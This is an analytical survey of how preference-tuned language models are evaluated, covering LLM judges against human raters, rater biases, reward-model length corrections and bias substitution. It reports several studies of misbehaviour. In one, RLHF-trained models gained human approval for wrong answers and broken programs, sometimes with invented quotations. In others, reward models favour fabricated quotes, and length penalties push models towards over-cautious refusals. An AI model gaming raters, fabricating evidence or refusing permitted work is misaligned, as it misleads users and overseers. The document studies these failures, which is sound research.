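Even when a study has enough votes and its raters agree, the ratings may measure something other than what the researcher cares about. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) shows a severe case of this in the SummEval dataset, which contains 1,600 summaries that 16 systems wrote from 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Narayanan had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model rate the same summaries.

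| Correlation | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with experts | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Judge with crowdworkers | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Experts with crowdworkers | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| One crowdworker with the other four | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

This judge would seem reasonably good if validated against the experts, but useless if validated against the crowdworkers. The experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did, so a weak judge does not explain the difference. Using a larger judge did not improve agreement with the crowd either. Between the smallest Qwen model, with 0.5 billion parameters, and the largest, average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05.

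The usual check on a panel is its **reliability**, which is how closely its average rating would match that of a second panel of the same kind. If R₁ is the reliability of one rater, a panel of k raters has reliability

R_k = kR₁ / (1 + (k − 1)R₁)

For coherence, one crowdworker had a reliability of 0.49, which gives 0.83 for the panel of five. The panel of three experts reached 0.79. Both panels pass because reliability is high whenever raters react to the same thing, even if that thing isn't coherence.

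**Validity** is whether the ratings measure what the study needs. To compare methods, the ratings must depend on which system wrote the text. The system accounted for 18% to 34% of the variance in the experts' ratings but only 0.6% to 1.2% in the crowd's, where random ratings would give about 0.9%. A researcher who used this crowd to check a judge's preference for one system over another would probably have found a tie, and could easily have dismissed a genuine fix as an artifact.

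It's unclear what the crowdworkers were reacting to. The source article explains 11% to 16% of the variance, compared with about 6% by chance, and summary length explains almost none. Most of their agreement remains unexplained. A data error that attached crowd ratings to the wrong summaries of the right article would produce a similar pattern. Narayanan checked the copy of the data against published agreement statistics, but such an error wouldn't change those statistics.

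The finding covers one dataset, one family of judges and one prompt template. The two panels also followed different procedures. The experts saw one another's first-round scores before their second round, and a standard measure of their agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71. The crowdworkers rated once, alone. So the gap may not reflect expertise, and Narayanan does not claim that either panel is right. But in machine translation, Markus Freitag and colleagues also found in 2021 that professional translators and crowdworkers ranked systems substantially differently.

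A comparison whose result nobody doubts is as useful for checking a panel as it is for checking a second judge.

### Reading the gap between people and a judge

Bell and colleagues compared methods using both human annotators and a model judge. Their method trains a model to draft an answer, criticise the draft against a list of principles in the prompt, and revise it. GPT models acted as judges during training, so the researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge in testing. They also recruited 162 people, who each judged five pairs. The majority of annotators preferred the trained model in 85.3% of comparisons, and the judge preferred it in 91.3%.

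Those figures combine two baselines, both of which use the untrained model. One has the principles in its prompt, and the other has additional prompts that take it through the same critique and revision. The table separates them, using totals calculated from the paper's results by domain, with ties counting as half a win.

| Comparison | Pairs | People | Judge | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
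| Principles in the prompt | 65 | 96% | 96% | 62 |
| Prompted critique and revision | 61 | 74% | 86% | 34 |
| Both baselines | 126 | 85.3% | 91.3% | 96 |
| Legal questions, both baselines | 32 | 84.4% | 64.1% | 19 |
| Everything | 158 | 85.1% | 85.8% | 115 |

The whole 6-point gap comes from the harder comparison. People and the judge almost always agreed when the baseline was weak. They agreed on just over half of the pairs when the baseline was prompted revision, which is the better test of whether the training itself helped. Agreement on easy comparisons is therefore weak evidence that a judge is reliable on close ones.

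The bottom row shows how an average can hide disagreement. Bell and colleagues left the legal questions out of their headline result because they doubted the judge there. They had good reason to, since one model's win rate over the first baseline was 48.7% when the judge was given all 53 legal principles and 15.8% when it was given 12 of them, and they disclose the results. With the legal questions included, the overall win rates from people and the judge differ by less than a point, but only because the judge's win rates were higher than people's in some domains and lower in another. A validation study needs to report agreement on individual pairs as well as the two win rates.

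Even the 6-point gap is not clear evidence of judge bias. It comes only from the 30 pairs on which people and the judge disagreed, and its standard error is between 2 and 4 points, depending on how many of those disagreements involve ties. Rater noise could also explain it. If the majority vote had been random on about 15% of pairs and had otherwise matched the judge, a rate of 91.3% would have fallen to 85.3%. That much noise is plausible, since individual annotators matched the majority of their peers only 52% to 73% of the time, depending on the domain.

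How a study combines votes also changes the gap between human and judge preferences. When every vote is counted separately, people preferred the trained model 66% to 76% of the time in the three headline domains, while the judge preferred it 86% to 94% of the time. Majority voting exaggerates a consistent preference. If each of five raters independently has a 70% chance of preferring an answer, the majority prefers it 84% of the time. Both ways of counting are valid, but a judge's 91% is 6 points above a majority-vote figure of 85% and 17 points above a single-vote figure of 74%.

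People still preferred the method in 74% of the harder comparisons, which is the most important result for the method. A gain can be real even when a judge's win rate exaggerates it. If people had preferred the method only 50% of the time, the gain would have looked like an artifact. Their strong preference in the easier comparison would have ruled out the explanation that they couldn't tell answers apart.

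Length could still have influenced both the judge and the people, because the trained models' final answers were on average about twice as long as those from prompted revision. Bell and colleagues therefore looked at pairs in which both systems revised and the trained model's answer was the same length or shorter. The judge preferred the trained model's answer in 73% of these pairs for Mistral 7B, 76% for Tulu 3 8B and 45% for OLMo 3 7B. The OLMo figure was 55% without the length restriction, but with 62 pairs the drop could be chance. The check relied on the judge's verdicts, so it can't rule out a length bias among the people.

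### When the judges disagree with people and with each other

In *PolyAlign*, Sai Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) wanted models to answer more as people would in each kind of situation, instead of in one assistant style. They sorted training examples into "buckets" by language, conversation type, kind of response and length. One method, bucket fine-tuning, gives each bucket equal weight. Another, HDPO, adds a term to DPO that penalises answers unlike the human ones in the same bucket.

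People rated 100 English answers from each method, 25 from each of four small models. Two LLM judges also scored the methods. The table shows the judges' overall scores, averaged across the four models.

| English answers | People (1–5) | Qwen judge (0–100) | Llama judge (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.75 | 58 | 58 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.50 | 77 | 73 |
| DPO | 3.30 | 72 | 67 |
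| Bucket fine-tuning | 4.72 | 77 | 72 |
| HDPO | 4.81 | 64 | 68 |

People rated HDPO highest, though its lead over bucket fine-tuning is too small to mean much. The judges' scores for HDPO differed most when the trained model was Qwen 2.5 1.5B, with 51 from the Qwen judge and 71 from the Llama judge. Sai Teja and colleagues suggest that general-purpose judges favour a familiar assistant style and so undervalue HDPO. The results of Samanta and colleagues make this believable, but it is also a convenient explanation for a method's bad scores.

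The two judges agreed with each other but disagreed with people in one case, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with HDPO. The judges scored it 51 and 55, equivalent to about 3.1 on a five-point scale. People gave the four models an average of 4.81, so this one must have averaged at least 4.2 even if the other three received perfect scores. People and judges used different rubrics, and the 25 answers that people saw may have been unusually good, but the difference is large.

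DPO is the more useful example for anyone relying on a second judge. In English, the two judges scored it 13 and 10 points above the starting model, while people scored it almost half a point lower out of five. A researcher who tested with one judge and confirmed with the other would have reported a solid improvement. This DPO setup used human-written answers as preferred and the model's own answers as rejected, so the result may not apply to DPO in general.

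There are two reasons to take the human ratings seriously. They were consistent, with a reliability of 0.95 for the average of the four English raters, and a separate blinded test put the methods in the same order. In that test, people tried to identify the kind of situation an answer was meant for. They succeeded for 82% of answers from HDPO, 78% from bucket fine-tuning, 64% from ordinary fine-tuning, 52% from the starting model and 48% from DPO. But the test measures fit to the situation, which is what the new methods optimise, so it doesn't show that the answers were more accurate.

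### The biases of human raters

Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers because the answers were assertive, sycophantic or verbose. A method could therefore win human comparisons just by making a model sound more certain. The size of these biases varies between groups of raters. For instance, length had by far the largest weight of any style feature in Chatbot Arena's votes, but its correlation with the SummEval crowd's ratings was never above 0.09. Researchers who suspect a length or tone bias need to measure it in their own raters.

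What raters have heard about a model also affects their ratings. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each use one of six GPT or Claude models after reading a page that either described the model accurately or presented it as a stronger or weaker one. They chose the sample size with a pilot and a power analysis, aiming for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Before using the model, people who had read the stronger description rated its intelligence 5.46 out of 7, against 4.79 for those who had read the weaker one. After three tasks, the gap was smaller but had not closed.

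The description had no detectable effect on the quality of people's work, but using a stronger model improved it. Changes in people's opinions depended on whether the model had met their expectations, but not measurably on the quality of the work. The study could easily have missed a modest relationship with quality, however, because its quality scores were noisy. GPT-5 graded the work, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.30 with human ratings. The human raters agreed with one another no better than that.

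Morabito and colleagues recommend hiding the model's identity or measuring expectations alongside the ratings. Their experiment measured impressions of a whole model rather than votes between two anonymous answers. But if raters know which answers came from the new method, the same effect could favour it. Hiding the name may not be enough if raters can recognise a model from its style.

Preferences between AI answers can be weakly held. Wu asked 50 people to choose the better of two answers and then explain the choice. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly showed the answer the person had rejected. People didn't object in 91% of these cases, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer. Poor memory may be part of the reason, since the explanation page showed only one answer. Studies often collect explanations as a quality check, but these results show that a sensible-sounding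 explanation is weak evidence of a considered choice. They don't show that the votes were wrong, because the swaps happened after the vote.

Participants in Wu's study agreed with the dataset's existing preference labels only 56.1% of the time. If votes on close pairs are that unstable, most of the information in a human study comes from the clearer pairs.

### Approval without correctness

Blinding and large samples don't help when raters cannot tell whether an answer is right. Wen and colleagues tested this by applying RLHF to 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks with known answers: answering questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and writing programs. Raters had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program. They did not know whether an output came from before or after training, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

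| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers that people approved |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model trained for the task | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, reward for passing two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The last column includes only cases where the model was wrong both before and after training, so a change in accuracy can't explain the rise. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and still made more mistakes. Some of those programs passed every test that the raters wrote but failed the full set, and some of the wrong answers to questions included invented quotations and statistics.

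The paper presented this as a result of ordinary RLHF, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that claim in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* after inspecting the code and finding what they consider major bugs. In the question task, training cut each passage to 482 tokens, which usually removed the information needed to answer. The reward model did not see the passage at all. Under these conditions, a model can do little except guess and argue persuasively.

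Chandna and colleagues re-ran one of the three settings with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy then rose along with the reward. When they kept the new model and the reasoning but shortened the passages again, accuracy was much lower, but it did not decline during training as it had in the original setup, so the new model or the reasoning must account for part of the difference. They did not repeat the human study.

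In their reply, members of the original team say that truncation is common in training software and that withholding the passage imitated supervisors with no time to read it. Even so, the experiment is now poor evidence about how often standard RLHF misleads people. The measurements of the raters are more reliable, since they compare human verdicts with known answers and don't depend on why the model learned to sound convincing. They show that a training method can raise human approval substantially without making answers more accurate, at least when the raters have little time.

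*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured satisfaction and misleading language before and after RLHF. After training, the share of answers that received the top satisfaction rating rose sharply, to more than 80%. Empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and technically true but misleading statements also became more common on a benchmark of marketplace conversations.

### When preference is the target

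A developer might reply that the product exists to satisfy users' preferences, so if users prefer longer stories or a warmer tone, a method that provides them has improved the product. This seems right for matters of taste. It also makes human studies more important, because any systematic difference between a judge's preferences and those of the product's users is then an error by the judge. The quality of social dialogue is mostly a matter of taste, and the judges that Samanta and colleagues tested were close to useless there.

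The study's participants should then be the product's users, or people close to them. The ratings from SummEval's two panels barely agreed, and paid annotators may differ from users just as much.

The reply is much weaker when users want something they can't easily check. Someone who asks for a working program and approves a broken one has not revealed a preference for broken programs. Chandna and colleagues criticize Wen's experiment but say that training on feedback from users has already led deployed systems to mislead people. They distinguish this from training on feedback from paid annotators, which the original paper studied. To test whether approval reflects a real preference, a developer could tell a sample of users which answers were wrong and ask them to choose again.

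## Theory and training experiments: whether a bias is removed or moved

A human study can show that people prefer a corrected model's answers, but it may not reveal what else the correction changed. Reward models usually over-reward several features at once. If a length penalty makes answers shorter but also more overconfident, a check on length will show that the correction worked, and raters who can't verify the facts may miss the overconfidence. Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution. They prove that no score from a fixed evaluation set can rule it out in general, and they produced an apparent case by training a small Llama model with a length penalty.

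### Subtracting a reward's reliance on a feature

The theory starts from a list of measurable features of an answer, such as length, stated confidence and agreement with the user. A reward's linear reliance on these features is the vector

g = (E[ΦΦᵀ])⁻¹ E[Φr]

where Φ is the list of features written as a column, r is the reward and E is an average over a fixed evaluation set. These are the coefficients from an ordinary regression of reward on the features. If the coefficient for length is 0.5, one extra unit of length goes with half a unit of extra reward when the other features stay the same.

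The standard correction subtracts the part of the reward that the regression attributes to one feature:

r′ = r − gᵢφᵢ

A length penalty has the same form, except that someone chooses the coefficient by hand. On the evaluation set that supplied gᵢ, the corrected reward has zero reliance on feature i and the same reliance as before on every other feature. This follows from the algebra of regression for any reward model and any data, so a researcher who tests for leftover length bias on that set will always find none.

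Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if average quality does not depend on it once the prompt and the other features are fixed. Under this definition, length often counts as relevant to quality, because longer answers can contain more.

### Five possible outcomes

We classify a correction by comparing two models trained from the same starting model with the same β, one on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. The classification depends on whether average quality differs between them and whether the average of any spurious feature other than the target differs.

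| Average quality | No other spurious feature changed | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Success | Success with side effects |
| Stayed the same | No effect | Bias substitution (neutral) |
| Fell | Overcorrection | Bias substitution (harmful) |

The definition counts a change in either direction, so a length correction that also reduced flattery and left quality unchanged would count as bias substitution, even though the side effect is desirable. The definition also uses only averages, so it would show no change if half of the answers became more confident and the other half became less confident by the same amount.

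### A worked example

Suppose a reward model adds up three features with equal weight: length, confidence and quality. Only quality matters to users. We measure each feature in standard deviations from the starting model's average, and assume that the features follow a normal distribution. The exact solution of the RLHF objective then gives a simple formula for the trained model:

average of feature k = (1/β) × sum over features j of (correlation of k with j) × (weight of j)

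Training can increase a feature directly, because the reward includes it, or indirectly, because in the starting model's answers it tends to accompany something else that the reward includes.

In this invented case, β is 2. Longer answers hedge more, so length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5. Longer answers are also slightly better, so length and quality have a correlation of 0.3. Confidence and quality are unrelated.

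| Average after training | Original reward | Length subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Length | (1 − 0.5 + 0.3)/2 = 0.40 | (−0.5 + 0.3)/2 = −0.10 |
| Confidence | (−0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.25 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| Quality | (0.3 + 1)/2 = 0.65 | 1/2 = 0.50 |

The correction shortens answers as intended, but confidence doubles and quality falls, so this is harmful bias substitution. The reward for each unit of confidence does not change. Confidence rises because the original reward's pressure towards long answers also encouraged hedging, and the correction removed that pressure. Lamparth and colleagues describe such cases as optimization pressure moving to another feature, but in this example the pressure towards confidence already existed and had been offset by the pressure towards hedging.

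Suppose the researcher tests the reward model on a fixed set of answers in which the three features are unrelated. The correlation between reward and length drops from 0.58 to zero. The correlation between reward and quality rises from 0.58 to 0.71, and the reward model picks the better of two random answers 75% of the time instead of 70%. All three measures improve even though the trained model is worse.

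Part of the loss comes from the scale of the rewards. Subtracting length reduces their standard deviation on the evaluation set from 1.73 to 1.41, which affects training because halving every reward has the same effect as doubling β. If we multiply the corrected reward by 1.22 to restore its original spread, average quality after training is 0.61 instead of 0.50. Most of the loss disappears, but confidence rises further, also to 0.61. Rescaling doesn't change ranking accuracy, so ranking accuracy can't be used to detect the difference. Lamparth and colleagues recommend rescaling the corrected reward, or at least reporting its spread before and after the correction.

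### The impossibility theorem

The theorem generalises this mismatch between the evaluation set and the trained model. For any β, there are four starting models with the same evaluation set, reward, correction, features and true quality, yet training leads to four different outcomes. Anything calculated from the evaluation set is therefore the same in all four cases, even if the researcher knows the true quality of every answer in it. This includes ranking accuracy on RewardBench and RM-Bench, and linear reliance itself.

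The proof is an explicit construction. This version uses the reward from the worked example, again with β = 2. The third starting model is the one already described.

| Length–confidence correlation | Length–quality correlation | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.25 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | Success with side effects |
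| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.25 | −0.15 | Harmful bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | Overcorrection |

In the published proof, the two spurious features have a correlation of +0.5, instead of the −0.5 in this table. With a positive correlation, the second feature falls along with length, so the paper's example of harmful substitution contains less of both spurious features. Reversing the sign doesn't affect the rest of the argument, and it produces the case people worry about, in which the second feature rises as length falls.

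The theorem shows only that such starting models exist, not how common they are. It also assumes that the evaluation set contains no information about the starting model. If the set consisted of the starting model's own answers, a researcher who knew β could estimate both trained models' averages without training either one, by weighting each answer by exp(r/β) for the first and exp(r′/β) for the second. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this exception, but note that the estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely produces.

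Fixed-set scores remain informative in practice. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Xueru Wen and colleagues (2025), who trained ten reward models with increasing amounts of label noise. They optimised against each one and scored the results with the other reward models. RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the outcome when the reward model picked the best of several answers, and 0.61 under PPO. A good benchmark score is therefore reasonable evidence about a reward model, but it is not enough to show that a correction succeeded.

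The choice of evaluation set can also change the correction. In a simulation, Lamparth and colleagues used a reward that depended on both length and its square. On a set of answers of average length, the estimated reliance on length was 1.0. On a set whose answers were 1.5 standard deviations shorter, it was −1.4, so the correction added reward for length instead of removing it. With the same starting model, the first correction led to harmful substitution and the second to success with side effects. The simulation confirms the mathematics, but its correlations are invented, so it doesn't show how often this happens with real language models.

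### What a researcher would need to measure

A second theorem shows that, under certain assumptions, measuring average quality and the average of every other spurious feature in the two trained models' answers is enough to tell the outcomes apart. It assumes that rewards, quality and features stay within finite bounds on the starting model's answers, that no feature duplicates a combination of the others, and that each feature can vary while the rest stay fixed. The last assumption is only approximately true of text, since a ten-word answer has no room for twenty exclamation marks.

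The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by these same measurements. The theorem is mainly useful as a checklist, and the hardest item to measure is average quality. If an LLM judge measures it and shares a bias with the reward model, an overcorrection can look like a success. Lamparth and colleagues advise using a judge that is independent of the reward, which brings back the problem of finding judges whose errors are unrelated to the reward model's.

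The impossibility theorem doesn't apply to length-controlled AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, because both score answers that the trained model writes. They can estimate the change in quality, subject to the biases of their judges and voters. But neither measures changes in confidence, flattery or other features that the correction didn't target. A higher score therefore doesn't show whether a successful correction had side effects, and a lower score could result from either overcorrection or substitution. None of the 30 correction papers that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported everything on the checklist.

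The checklist also applies to DPO, because it requires only answers from the two trained models. The impossibility theorem holds for DPO when the correction acts on its implicit reward, β log(π/π₀). The theorem has no exact counterpart for methods that change the DPO loss and retrain, although the paper predicts the same problem there.

Lamparth and colleagues suggest testing each correction on at least two starting models from different families, since the starting model alone can determine the outcome. They also treat a change as zero if it lies within its margin of error. This rule gives a false alarm about 5% of the time when testing one feature and at least one false alarm about 40% of the time when testing ten unrelated features, so a long list of features needs a stricter threshold.

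A short list of features to track, by contrast, can miss some biases. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They also cite an audit by Zifan Wang, Iván Arcuschin and Arthur Conmy (2026) of the reward model used in their own training experiment. The reward model gave higher scores to responses with triple spaces between words or fabricated quotations from named officials, while a strong LLM judge marked them down. A researcher who tracked only the three recommended features would miss a shift towards either.

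### Training with a length penalty

To look for bias substitution in real training, Lamparth and colleagues started from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and used an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each prompt, four in this case, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward was

r(x, y) − λ × (number of tokens)/100

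with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. They ran each setting with four random seeds, for 600 steps per run.

They then gave the models 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 1,000 open questions from TriviaQA. On TriviaQA, the models also stated a probability that their answer was correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked these answers against the reference answers.

| | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
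|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per answer | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Ability of confidence to separate right from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The control, training without the penalty (λ = 0), left TriviaQA accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, so the damage at λ = 8 came from the penalty and not from reinforcement learning in general. Lamparth and colleagues classify the λ = 8 setting as harmful bias substitution because stated confidence rose while factual accuracy fell.

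Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points at λ = 0 and by 43 points at λ = 8. About four fifths of that increase came from lower accuracy and one fifth from higher stated confidence. Without the 4-point rise in confidence, the result would count as overcorrection. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward for confidence caused the loss of accuracy, or measure refusals, which could also have lowered the TriviaQA score.

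The harmful penalty was also very strong relative to the length growth it had to correct. Training without a penalty added only 12 tokens to the average answer. A λ of 4 removed that growth with no statistically clear loss of accuracy, while a λ of 8 cut answers to 22 tokens below the starting model's average. At roughly four characters per token, even λ = 4 is about ten times the common default of 0.001 per character, although the two constants apply to reward models with different scales. The experiment is good evidence that an excessive length penalty can damage something other than length, but weaker evidence against a penalty that only restores the original length.

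The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 is wide, from 0.29 to 0.52. Sampling 1,000 questions accounts for only about 3 points either way, so most of the uncertainty must come from differences between the four seeds. Some runs probably lost far more accuracy than others.

Sycophancy showed no clear change. When a user challenged a correct answer, models switched to a wrong one 58% of the time at λ = 0, 65% at λ = 4 and 60% at λ = 8. An earlier analysis by Lamparth and colleagues gave some reason to expect an effect. It covered 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and the answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter. But that link is observational. Giving in to a challenge also differs from endorsing someone's conduct, so the experiment doesn't settle whether a length penalty encourages flattery.

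Yuchun Miao and colleagues (2025) found a different side effect when they applied a similar length penalty to three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The trained models' win rate, as judged by GPT-4, still declined late in training, and their answers drifted towards over-cautious refusals. The evidence for the refusals is a set of examples, without a measured comparison against unpenalised training. If the two results hold up, they suggest that the side effect of a length penalty depends on the reward model or the starting model.

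### Re-testing published corrections

Testing reward models with best-of-N selection takes less compute than training twelve models, because the reward model only picks its top-scoring answer out of N. Lamparth and colleagues had Llama 3.2 1B write 64 answers to each prompt, then compared the selections of five reward models with and without two published length corrections.

One method was local regression, which subtracts the typical reward at each length. The other was a linear probe from Fein and colleagues. They average a reward model's internal activations over long answers and over short answers to the same prompts, and use the difference between the two averages as a direction p. Before the model calculates a reward, they remove the part of each new activation h that lies along p, leaving h − (p·h)p.

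Local regression greatly reduced the correlation between reward and length when answers to different AlpacaEval prompts were pooled. The average size of the correlation across the five reward models fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N selection only compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average size rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

An invented example shows how both can happen. One prompt has answers of 100 and 200 tokens, each with a reward of 0. Another has answers of 500 and 600 tokens, each with a reward of 4. The reward model has no length preference within either prompt, but a straight line fitted to all four answers rises by about 0.94 per 100 tokens. Subtracting that line removes the pooled correlation, but it also gives the shorter answer to each prompt a lead of about 0.94, which creates a bias towards brevity when selecting between answers to the same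 prompt.

The win rates in this table compare the answers selected with each correction against those selected without it.

| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation: none, regression, probe | Length-controlled win rate: regression, probe |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.17, 0.05, 0.01 | 50.4, 54.4 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.06, −0.10, −0.01 | 48.7, 46.2 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.13, −0.07, 0.09 | 50.1, 51.5 |
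| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.07, −0.14, 0.03 | 48.2, 51.7 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.09, −0.23, 0.04 | 51.2, 51.8 |

Regression lowered the win rate for two reward models and raised it for two, and the fifth result was inconclusive. These are small effects on a judged score. The clearest failure was on GSM8K, where a program can check the answers. With the AllenAI model, regression lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%, a net loss of about 29 correct answers out of 807.

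The within-prompt correlation used the right comparisons, but it was not a reliable guide to answer quality either. Regression left the smallest Skywork model with the strongest bias towards short answers in the table, yet its win rate improved. The probe nearly eliminated the AllenAI model's length correlation but produced the largest drop in win rate in the table.

The test also favoured the probe in some ways. Fein and colleagues built the probe from pairs of answers to the same prompt, which matches how best-of-N works, and the two papers share their first two authors. Lamparth and colleagues applied regression at its default strength, although its inventors meant the strength to be adjustable. The re-test did not measure confidence or any other off-target feature, so the failures could be either overcorrection or substitution.

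### Varying the strength of a correction

A correction that fails at one strength might have worked at half of it. In a dose-response design, researchers repeat the experiment at several strengths:

r′ = r − c × gᵢφᵢ

where c is 0 for no correction and 1 for the full one. If quality is highest at some intermediate value, the full correction was too strong and a weaker one would help. If quality never rises above its level at c = 0, the correction is probably removing something useful, and changing its strength won't rescue it. The worked example behaves in the second way, since quality falls by 0.15c at every strength.

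Researchers can also plot the evaluator's score and the off-target features against c. An artifact is likely if the evaluator's score keeps rising while checkable accuracy stays flat or falls. A side effect that grows steadily with c is easier to attribute to the correction than a difference between two runs, which might be due to chance.

Fein and colleagues ran the same kind of sweep on a different bias, reward models' tendency to favour confident statements. They appended statements of low, medium or high confidence to answers and tested whether a reward model favoured higher confidence on the questions it could answer correctly. A higher correlation in this table means better calibration.

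| Reward model | No correction | Half strength | Full strength | 1.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

If tested only at full strength, the probe would look very good for the Skywork Qwen model and harmful for the two Llama models. The sweep shows that half strength also helped the AllenAI model and did not harm the Skywork Llama model. These scores are on fixed answers, so they don't show what a model trained on the corrected reward would do. For some biases, there may also be no strength that works well. When Fein and colleagues tried to remove reward models' preference for agreeing with users, they could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also losing agreement with users who were right or causing other problems.

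The length-penalty experiment tested two penalty strengths, and neither improved TriviaQA accuracy, which was 0.56 with no penalty, 0.52 with the weaker one and 0.41 with the stronger. A much weaker penalty could still help, because even the weaker one tested cancelled all of the growth in length.

*Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) varied the strength of a length correction during training on mathematics problems. The study first trained a critic, a network that predicts whether an answer will turn out to be correct, then used its predictions as the reward for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The critic gave longer answers lower scores. Much of this was legitimate, because longer answers were more often wrong. But among answers to the same problem that were all correct or all incorrect, longer ones still scored lower, with a correlation of −0.43 between length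 and score.

Because a program could check every answer, Li and colleagues were able to separate this bias from the useful signal. They sorted 512 answers into ten groups by length. For each group, they compared the average score of its correct answers with the average for all correct answers, did the same for incorrect answers, and averaged the two differences to get the correction for that length.

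In an invented example, short correct answers score 0.9 and long correct ones 0.8, while short incorrect answers score 0.3 and long incorrect ones 0.2. If 80% of short answers are correct but only 20% of long ones, short answers average 0.78 and long ones 0.32. A correction based on length alone would treat the whole gap of 0.46 as bias. Comparing short and long answers that are equally correct gives a bias of 0.10, and the other 0.36 reflects real differences in correctness.

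When Li and colleagues used the uncorrected score as the reward, answers shrank by 73% within 100 steps as the model stopped reasoning. They then trained with the corrected score at four strengths. Answers drifted shorter or longer depending on the strength, and accuracy eventually declined in all four runs. At 56% strength, accuracy on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition peaked at 29.2%, then fell below that of ordinary training on checked answers, which had peaked at 25.0%. Meanwhile, the share of answers that finished within the token limit dropped from 36% to 2%.

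A researcher would have reported that the correction beat training on the true outcome if they had stopped at the peak, but that it failed if they had stopped later. The peak is uncertain because it comes from a single run and is the best of many evaluations on only 30 problems. The changes in length are more reliable, and they show that whatever length bias remained at each strength was enough to change the length of the model's outputs during long training.

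Li and colleagues eventually replaced the continuous score with a reward of 1 if the corrected score exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Once an answer passes, changing its length cannot increase its reward. Answer length stayed within 13% of its starting value in three runs of more than 300 steps. One of the resulting models averaged 41.1% on four tests, close to the 41.8% from training on checked answers.

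Even this reward became less accurate as the model changed. At the start, the share of training answers that earned a 1 was at most one percentage point above the share that were correct. By step 300, the gap was about 5 points. The reward rate had risen by roughly 5 or 6 points, but only 1 or 2 of those came from additional correct answers. The researchers could measure this evaluator artifact unusually directly only because they could check every answer.

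## Ablations across datasets, model sizes and random seeds

The threshold reward kept answer length steady in one 4-billion-parameter model working on mathematics, but another model or dataset might have given a different result. Researchers can test this directly by repeating the comparison and changing one thing at a time, such as the dataset, the model, the amount of tuning or the random seed. The seed determines the chance details of training, such as the order of the examples. Researchers loosely call these repeats ablations.

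If a method repairs a real flaw, it should help most where that flaw has the largest effect. For example, DPO's sum over tokens can reward length only if the two answers in a pair differ in length, so dividing by length should help most on datasets with large length differences and do almost nothing on datasets without them. If the gain depends instead on the benchmark, the model family or the number of settings the researchers tried, repairing the supposed flaw probably didn't cause it.

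A genuine fix can improve scores in only some experiments, because some models may not have the flaw and a test can't show an improvement if every method already scores near the top. Such a gain is more believable if the researchers can explain why it appears where it does, and even more believable if they predicted the pattern in advance.

### Equal tuning

Suppose two methods are equally good, and scores vary by chance between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. A researcher tries 24 settings for one method and keeps the best score, but runs the other only once. On average, the tuned method will lead by about 2 points through luck alone. The lead will be larger if the settings also affect the scores.

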